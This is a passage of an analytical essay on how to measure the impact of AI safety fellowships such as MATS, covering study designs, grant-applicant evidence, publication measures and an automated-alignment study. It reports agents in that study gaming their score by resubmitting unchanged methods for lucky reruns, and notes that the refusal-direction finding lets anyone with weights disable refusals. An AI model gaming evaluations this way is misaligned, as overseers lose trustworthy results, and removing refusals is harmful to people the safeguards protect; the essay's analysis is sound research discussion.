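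MATS's score wouldn't work well as the cut-off, since mentors make the final choice and some applicants reach them by other routes. For summer 2026, outside Neel Nanda's process, MATS advanced 118 applicants on recommendations for particular streams, and streams ranked 11% of them. The line between the 126 applicants who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list would be a cleaner cut-off. With that many applicants per round, a study would need four or five rounds to reach 760. If a quarter of the people on the waiting list later got in, being above the cut-off would raise the chance of a place by only 75 percentage points, and the number needed would grow to 760 / 0.75², or about 1,350.

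Past rounds can't easily fill the gap, because summer 2026 was the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Thomas-Walters recognises that most single programmes are too small and proposes pooling several. Failing that, she would compare near-misses with people who barely got in. That takes fewer people but overstates the programme's effect, since those who got in were probably slightly better to begin with.

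Even a precise result would apply only to borderline applicants. Someone who has worked with ML4Good objected that a course for 15 people may exist mainly for its best three, who never come near the cut-off. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also among the most likely to have found a role in AI safety without the fellowship. Nobody has tested this for alignment fellowships, but a similar argument makes sense for first papers, because an applicant with a publication record has already shown she can write one.

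#### A draw among near-equal applicants

A programme could admit its clear favourites, then fill the last 30 places by lottery from 60 applicants it can't confidently separate. Three rounds, which would take a year at MATS, would provide 180 people, close to the 190 needed. The two groups would differ only by chance, so there would be no slope to estimate.

Rejected applicants can spoil this comparison by joining other programmes or reapplying. Suppose a quarter of those who lose the draw soon join an equally effective fellowship. Their group's publication rate rises from 40% to 45%, the difference shrinks to 15 points, and the study needs about 340 people. Good rejection letters make this more likely, because they suggest alternatives. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, argues that every organisation should at least point rejected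 applicants to other ways of learning. This helps applicants, but the comparison would then measure what this programme adds to the alternatives rather than what fellowships achieve in general. A funder deciding whether to pay for more places at MATS would want to know what the programme adds.

Kidd opposes randomising admissions. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he thinks giving a top mentor a slightly worse fellow could do a lot of harm when advanced AI may be only a few years away. He also says that important results, such as new organisations, appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. The mentors' role in selection is a serious practical obstacle, but a stream could randomise only among candidates its mentor would happily take. The delay matters less for first publications, many of which appear within a year.

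How much a programme loses by drawing lots also depends on how well mentors can tell close candidates apart. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating barely changed over time, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. One of the two who later did best had initially looked below average. If initial ratings are this unstable, drawing lots between candidates half a point apart would be very little worse than choosing the higher-rated one.

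Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) ran such a trial in another field, randomly offering high-achieving African candidates for graduate school a mentor and financial help with applications. In the control group, 16% enrolled in Europe or North America, and the offer nearly doubled that share. The outcome was enrolment, not research, but the result suggests that help can have large effects on strong candidates who lack money, information or ways to prove their ability.

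#### People who turned down a place

A comparison between fellows and people who declined an offer includes the strongest applicants, and mentors wanted everyone in both groups. But people decline for reasons that affect how soon they publish. Some take research jobs and may publish quickly, which would make the fellowship appear to save less time than it does. Others have lost interest in alignment and may never publish, which would have the opposite effect. An evaluator would have to record each person's reason for declining and compare fellows with decliners who had similar alternatives.

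There may also be too few people who decline offers. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026 and had 120 fellows, so as few as six people may have declined. At that rate, finding 50 would take more than eight rounds.

### What studies of grant applicants find

Science funders have far more data on the people they reject than fellowship programmes do. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed people who applied to the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016 for a first grant as lead researcher. Of the 859 who reached the final stage, 408 received an award. The scores were too incomplete to compare applicants just above and below the funding cut-off, so Stavropoulou and Viney estimated each applicant's chance of success from characteristics such as age, earlier funding and publications. They then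 gave more weight to unsuccessful applicants who resembled the winners. An unsuccessful applicant with an estimated 75% chance gets a weight of 3 (0.75/0.25), and one with a 25% chance gets a weight of 1/3.

Over at least five years, the award had no detectable effect on the number of publications (−0.001 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.14). Research income rose by 0.6 standard deviations, and income from grants the person led rose by 1.2. Women who won an award received about a quarter of a standard deviation more citations than comparable women who didn't, and there was no significant effect for men. The difference between the sexes in citations per year could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

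Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award elsewhere. This gives a cleaner comparison between funded and unfunded people, but it removes some of the most successful members of the rejected group, which should make the award look better. An alignment programme would have the same problem if it excluded rejected applicants who later joined another fellowship, so it should keep them in the comparison.

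A replication covering 109,624 applications to 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America illustrates how misleading a simple comparison can be. Of the applicants who won early funding, 26% won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who didn't. The researchers then compared only the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to each funding line. The rates were 20% and 18%, a gap of about three percentage points before rounding, with roughly a 9% probability that the true effect was zero or negative. About eight of the original 11 points therefore came from differences between the applicants. A fellowship that compared its fellows with everyone it rejected could overstate its effect just as badly.

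### When rejection seems to help

The same data show how failure can falsely appear beneficial. Among applicants close to the cutoff who later reapplied, those who had missed out the first time had the better citation record between applications. Their papers received 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 for the earlier winners. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern and concluded that an early setback makes scientists stronger.

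The advantage disappeared when the comparison included people who never reapplied. To see why, suppose there are 100 funded and 100 unfunded researchers. Half of each group have a citation score of 6 and half a score of 2, so both groups average 4. Twenty funded researchers reapply regardless of their scores, and their average is still 4. Ten unfunded researchers also reapply, all with a score of 6, because those with a score of 2 lack the confidence. Among people who reapply, rejection seems to have raised the average from 4 to 6, although nobody's work has changed.

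Returning MATS applicants could mislead an evaluator in the same way. Mentors ranked them more than twice as often as first-time applicants, but rejected applicants who made little progress in a few months of self-study may never have applied again. Using only returning applicants to estimate how fast people learn alone would therefore overestimate how well self-study works and underestimate how much time the fellowship saves. The comparison has to include everyone MATS rejected in the original round, even those who gave up on alignment.

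The grant results don't transfer easily to fellowships. The Medical Research Council's applicants had PhDs, were about 37 years old on average and already knew how to publish in their field. Many probably had a university post where they could continue their research after a rejection, whereas a rejected software engineer may go back to a full-time job and have only evenings for alignment. The awards mainly provided money, although two of the three schemes included training. A fellowship can supply a mentor, a research problem and a first lesson in running experiments, so it could speed up a career switcher who lacks all three more than a grant would speed up a medical scientist who lacks only funding.

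## What counts as a real contribution

Helping a fellow publish nine months sooner achieves little if the paper is of no use to anyone. Even *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned MATS analysis, calls publication a narrow outcome that leaves out other kinds of impact. Most of the better measures take longer to observe, so how slow newcomers appear depends partly on the measure chosen.

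### Seven measures

The dates in this table count from a programme's first day. The first four are based on the faster projects at MATS, Anthropic and LASR Labs, and the others are rough guesses.

| Measure | Earliest likely date | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 2–3 months | The fellow can explain a result in public | Nobody has to check it |
| Preprint | 3–5 months | The co-authors think the argument is complete | Authors are judging their own work |
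| Workshop paper | 6 months | Reviewers found it worth discussing | The work may be preliminary |
| Main-conference paper | 8–9 months | Several reviewers found it new and sound | Reviewers rarely rerun the experiments |
| Citations | a year or more | Other authors know the work | Popular topics attract more, and so do papers that others attack |
| Use in research or in a deployed safeguard | weeks for a tool, often years for an idea | Somebody relies on it | Companies may not reveal it, and well-connected fellows find users more easily |
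| Independent replication | usually over a year | The result doesn't depend on one team's code or luck | An unimportant result can replicate perfectly |

The later measures aren't always better. A defender of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, asked critics to count forum posts as well as peer-reviewed papers. That seems fair, because if a fellow finds wrong answers in a popular benchmark, a post the same week helps more people than a conference paper eight months later.

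Papers gather citations for years, so citation counts are hard to use for judging recent fellows. In an advert for its summer 2026 programme, MATS counted more than 160 papers, over 7,800 citations and an h-index of 40, which means 40 of the papers had at least 40 citations each. MATS now counts more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. If the two totals cover the same kinds of work, the number of papers has grown by about a third while citations have more than doubled. Much of the growth in citations probably comes from older papers. An h-index never falls and tends to rise with an organisation's size, so it is little help in judging the typical fellow.

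Averages can also hide where most of the impact comes from. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* considers it plausible that the top one to five of the cohort's 60 fellows account for most of the programme's impact. If that is right, a publication rate mostly describes the other 55 or more fellows, who together account for less than half of the impact. The postmortem adds that a fellow's impact is hard to judge until 3 to 12 months after the programme.

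### Why a stricter measure takes longer

Fellows spend some of the extra time doing additional work. According to the retrospective on MATS's spring 2024 extension, many fellows said the extension is often the only place where they produce work that outsiders can assess. If a symposium poster counts as a contribution, the measured time ends before the extension begins.

Each rejection delays acceptance by about four more months, because there are three main conferences a year and authors can submit a rejected paper to the next one within weeks. If a paper has a 40% chance each time and its authors keep trying, it will need 2.5 submissions on average, which adds six months compared with a paper accepted at the first attempt.

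Many authors stop trying to get a paper into a top-tier conference, so there may be no median time for getting one accepted. Only a third of the alumni in MATS's 2025 survey reported such a paper, so we can't calculate from the survey how long the typical respondent takes to get one.

### Three fellowship papers

*Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, came out of Neel Nanda's MATS stream in winter 2023–24. They found a single direction in a model's internal activations that largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request. The preprint appeared in June 2024, about five months after the cohort's first day. More than two years later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get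 round its safety training. The agents combined further training with edits to the refusal direction.

Other researchers clearly use this paper, but the number of users doesn't show what they use it for. Anyone who has a model's weights can apply the same finding to switch off its refusals.

The second paper had less time to attract users. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with very little human help. It was an Anthropic Fellows project, released with open code on 11 March 2026. Five months later, Chen and colleagues published a larger study of the same general idea, also from the Anthropic programme. The newer study doesn't fully replace *A3*, which deals with political bias, because Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* lists that as something the newer study didn't measure. Still, *A3* was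 the programme's latest work on its problem for only about as long as NeurIPS takes to review a paper. On a fast-moving topic, a main-conference acceptance can arrive after most readers have turned to newer work.

Chen and colleagues' paper makes stronger claims on Anthropic's blog than in the preprint. The blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the preprint's title drops "reliably" and restricts the claim to well-characterized failures. According to the blog's results section, the chosen methods preserve a model's general abilities, but in the preprint they only "largely" preserve them. These changes shift the emphasis and don't correct an error, but someone who read only the blog would draw a stronger conclusion. Counting papers doesn't capture this difference, since either version counts as one paper.

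### Carrying out an idea and having one

Suppose a mentor proposes a question, and in week four notices a flaw in the fellow's main experiment and suggests a better experiment. The fellow builds and runs it, then writes the paper. The paper is good evidence that she can carry out a project, but very little evidence that she could have chosen the question or noticed the flaw.

In *MATS mentor selection*, Daniel Filan of MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. A reader can't tell from a finished paper whether the fellow chose the project.

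There is a good case for treating execution as a full contribution, because ideas in this field are worth little until someone makes them work. Chen and colleagues collected training ideas from experienced researchers for seven kinds of alignment failure and tested them exactly as written. For three of the seven, no idea improved every safety benchmark while leaving the model's general abilities intact. Those ideas had passed review by a second expert, but nobody had refined them by running them, seeing what broke and adjusting them, which is most of what a fellow does. Doctoral students in laboratory sciences also commonly start on a supervisor's problem, and few people would say that they contribute nothing.

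The argument against counting the execution of someone else's idea as a real contribution is that the field is short of ideas. If ten mentors each have ideas for five projects, they can give 50 fellows one each, but a fifty-first fellow needs a new idea from somebody. A programme that only trains people to carry out others' ideas will eventually run out of ideas to give them. Execution is also the part of research that AI agents are taking over fastest, so it is becoming less valuable.

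Both arguments seem right, but they answer different questions. An executed project should count in full towards how much research a programme produces. Measuring how many research leaders it produces means ignoring the first paper and looking at the next one, or at any project the fellow starts without the original mentor. Using this second measure could easily add a year to the measured ramp-up time.

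### Reading an author list

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author is often the supervisor. Chen and colleagues follow this convention, listing Chen, the fellow, first and Jan Hendrik Kirchner of Anthropic last. Pure mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, so readers can't judge how much a mathematician contributed to an earlier paper from their position in the author list.

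An asterisk often marks joint first authors, as in the circuit-tracer paper, but the one beside Chen's name only gives an address for correspondence.

Joint first authorship is reasonable when two people did equal work, but it raises the share of fellows who count as first authors. If 20 fellows work in pairs and each pair writes one paper, a programme can report that all 20 have a first-author paper. If each of the ten papers named a single first author, the figure would be 50% for the same research. A short statement of who proposed the question, designed the experiments, ran them and wrote the text would be far more useful than the order of names. A hiring manager could also see from it which of these the fellow has yet to do.

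### What a fellow costs a mentor

At MATS's minimum of an hour a week, a ten-week main phase takes ten hours of a mentor's time per fellow. Nanda's meetings take 18 hours per pair over 12 weeks, or nine per fellow. But a mentor also has to read applications, design a project small enough to finish, answer messages, and edit a draft that may need restructuring twice. If this other work takes 30 hours per fellow, meetings make up about a quarter of the mentor's total time.

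How soon the fellow repays it depends on how much work she takes off the mentor's hands. Suppose she produces nothing useful for four weeks and then works 40 hours a week, and each of her hours saves the mentor 15 minutes. From week five, she saves the mentor ten hours a week. After *w* weeks the mentor has spent 30 + *w* hours and gained 10(*w* − 4). These are equal after 7.8 weeks. Other assumptions give very different answers:

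| One hour of the fellow's work saves the mentor | Meetings only | Plus 30 hidden hours | Plus 60 hidden hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 5.3 weeks | 15.3 weeks | 25.3 weeks |
| 15 minutes | 4.4 weeks | 7.8 weeks | 11.1 weeks |
| 30 minutes | 4.2 weeks | 5.8 weeks | 7.4 weeks |

Within six weeks, every fellow has saved their mentor more time than they took up in meetings. Once the hidden hours are included, a slow starter doesn't reach that point until well into the extension phase, and a fellow who leaves after ten weeks may never reach it. The table also applies only to work the mentor wanted done anyway. A project invented to suit a beginner may save the mentor no time, and then any benefit has to come from what the fellow does later.

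Mentors apparently think taking on fellows is worthwhile. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and asked for a total of about 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take 80. Some may have wanted future employees more than help with a project. Taking on fellows could also become less worthwhile if mentors can get similar help from AI agents, which don't need four weeks to become useful.

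### One overall impression

Mentors see more of a fellow's work than any reviewer does, so their ratings should show what each fellow is good at. MATS asks them to score fellows on four things: skill in their research area, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, applies principal component analysis to these scores. The first component, which is the single combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between fellows, explained 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of that variation in four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026.

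If the four scores were unrelated, each component would explain 25% of the variance. If every pair of scores had the same correlation *r*, the first component would explain (1 + 3*r*)/4, so the observed figures correspond to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59. A fellow whose mentor rates her highly for execution will therefore usually be rated highly for mission too.

The analysis attributes this correlation to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. That may be right, but people who are good at research might also know more about AI safety. The same mentor gives all four scores, so the data can't separate the two explanations. MATS could test this by asking research managers, who meet most fellows weekly, to score knowledge of AI safety while mentors score execution. If the two scores still correlated, one person's overall impression would be an unlikely explanation.

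Mentors also seem to make more distinctions than the analysis suggests. If every pair of scores were equally correlated, the other three components would each explain 10% to 13% of the variance, but the second explains 21% to 23% in every cohort. The stated reason for dismissing the second component, that it explains about 10% to 15%, contradicts the analysis's own table. The analysis also doesn't report which scores this component separates.

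A research plan has to argue that the project matters, but fellows' plan grades are too weakly related to publication for either to predict the other. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* covers three cohorts, in which plan grades had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings, and 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04 with having a publication. Each figure has a margin of about ±0.2, and few winter 2026 fellows had had time to publish, so there could still be a modest relationship. Either the grades are mostly noise, or arguing well for a project is a separate ability from finishing one.

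### Quick topics and important ones

Some critics think the fellowship format pushes people towards minor work. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a forum post, one MATS mentor wrote that a large majority of the projects at the programme's latest poster session looked shallow. The mentor accepted that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months, but objected that fellows' careers gain most from a project with something to show, even if their mentor wants them to spend their time thinking. This mentor had since chosen fellows who would be happy to think for the whole programme without feeling they had to produce anything.

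A second commenter argued that large organisations' demand for staff pulls MATS towards training people to carry out research, and that even good mentors don't necessarily know what is most important for the field. Another, who came to MATS with no doctorate or programming skills, had great difficulty finding a mentor who would take someone on to think and write, which is a real obstacle for some career switchers.

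MATS largely accepted the description but disputed that it was a problem. It said its fellows spend more time on experiments and less on strategy documents than fellows did three years earlier because mentors increasingly want people who can execute. It added that most of the technical mentors whom the second commenter rates highly seem to think fellows can learn research taste on the job. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows engaged with them. When someone suggested that fellows were too busy competing for extension funding, MATS pointed out that 75% of the previous cohort had received an extension.

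MATS also said that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. In the unsigned analysis, however, mentors' ratings were stable from summer 2024 to winter 2026.

MATS has a better answer on the choice of topics. For winter 2024–25, it asked 12 advisors to rate prospective mentors out of ten. It generally accepted those with an average of at least seven, and took some between five and seven to widen the range of research. This process does shift the balance between topics, as MATS accepted 11 of 18 mentor applicants in oversight and control but only 7 of 24 in interpretability, which was the subject of 52% of fellows' presentations a year earlier. However, variety among mentors doesn't remove the pressure to publish. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that over 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to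 their careers, and such fellows will tend to choose safe projects over important ones.

One person's impression of a poster session is weak evidence, and neither side has measured the importance of the research questions. A panel could score the importance of each project's question in a cohort without seeing the results or the authors' names. Comparing those scores with later publications would show whether the more important questions are less likely to lead to a paper.

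### Twenty-eight researchers and an automated search

Chen and colleagues' August study suggests that one common type of first project has become much cheaper. They used teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had introduced the general approach in April.

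The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes. Raising a model's benchmark result from 0.58 to 0.79 closes half the gap, because 0.21 is half of 0.42. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, whose scores were combined as a geometric mean, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were excluded.

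For comparison, 28 researchers recruited through Surge AI, a data company, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They were paid $150 an hour, could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and could not test or revise it.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five would cost roughly $130, excluding the processors. A single human idea could cost up to $1,200.

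On deception, the best human proposal came close to Claude's best method, although the averages were far apart. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%. The summary also states that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal somewhere between 60% and about 70%. It came from one researcher who had no chance to run any code. Both ideas used the same core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it.

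Chance also gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a random error of three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points too high, while the best of six human ideas would be about four points too high. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the team confirmed, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that chance would raise its score. A fellow facing a deadline could similarly rerun an experiment with different random seeds and report the best result.

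Luck can't explain all of the results, because the leading methods also improved on the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the same team ran those tests, and no independent team has replicated them yet.

A second comparison matters most for the question of credit. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so starting from a human idea gave no measurable benefit on these tasks. However, both groups had read the same literature review, so even the agents that chose their own direction had human ideas to work from.

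In 2024, taking a known failure and a small open model and finding a training method that raised scores on public benchmarks could have been a respectable first paper. The study makes that kind of fellowship project look much less impressive, because a mentor can now get a similar result over a weekend. A newcomer would have to add something else, such as a benchmark for a failure that nobody can yet measure, or a convincing explanation of why a method works. The study doesn't show that agents do better than fellows, since none of the 28 researchers was a newcomer, and fellows have weeks to iterate and can use agents themselves.

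Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people build the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find. Their own paper fits this division, since Chen's contribution as a fellow was a system for running and checking the agents, which produced the 1,601 methods. The paper gives a New York University correspondence address for Chen but doesn't say whether Chen came to alignment from another field.

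Much alignment research has no benchmark to measure progress against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that many important tasks are hard to supervise, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Human researchers would still be needed for these tasks, but as critics who can tell whether a persuasive argument is sound. A physicist three months into a fellowship may well be able to find a mistake in a derivation, but judging whether the whole argument addresses the right danger takes research taste, which fellows have had the least time to develop.
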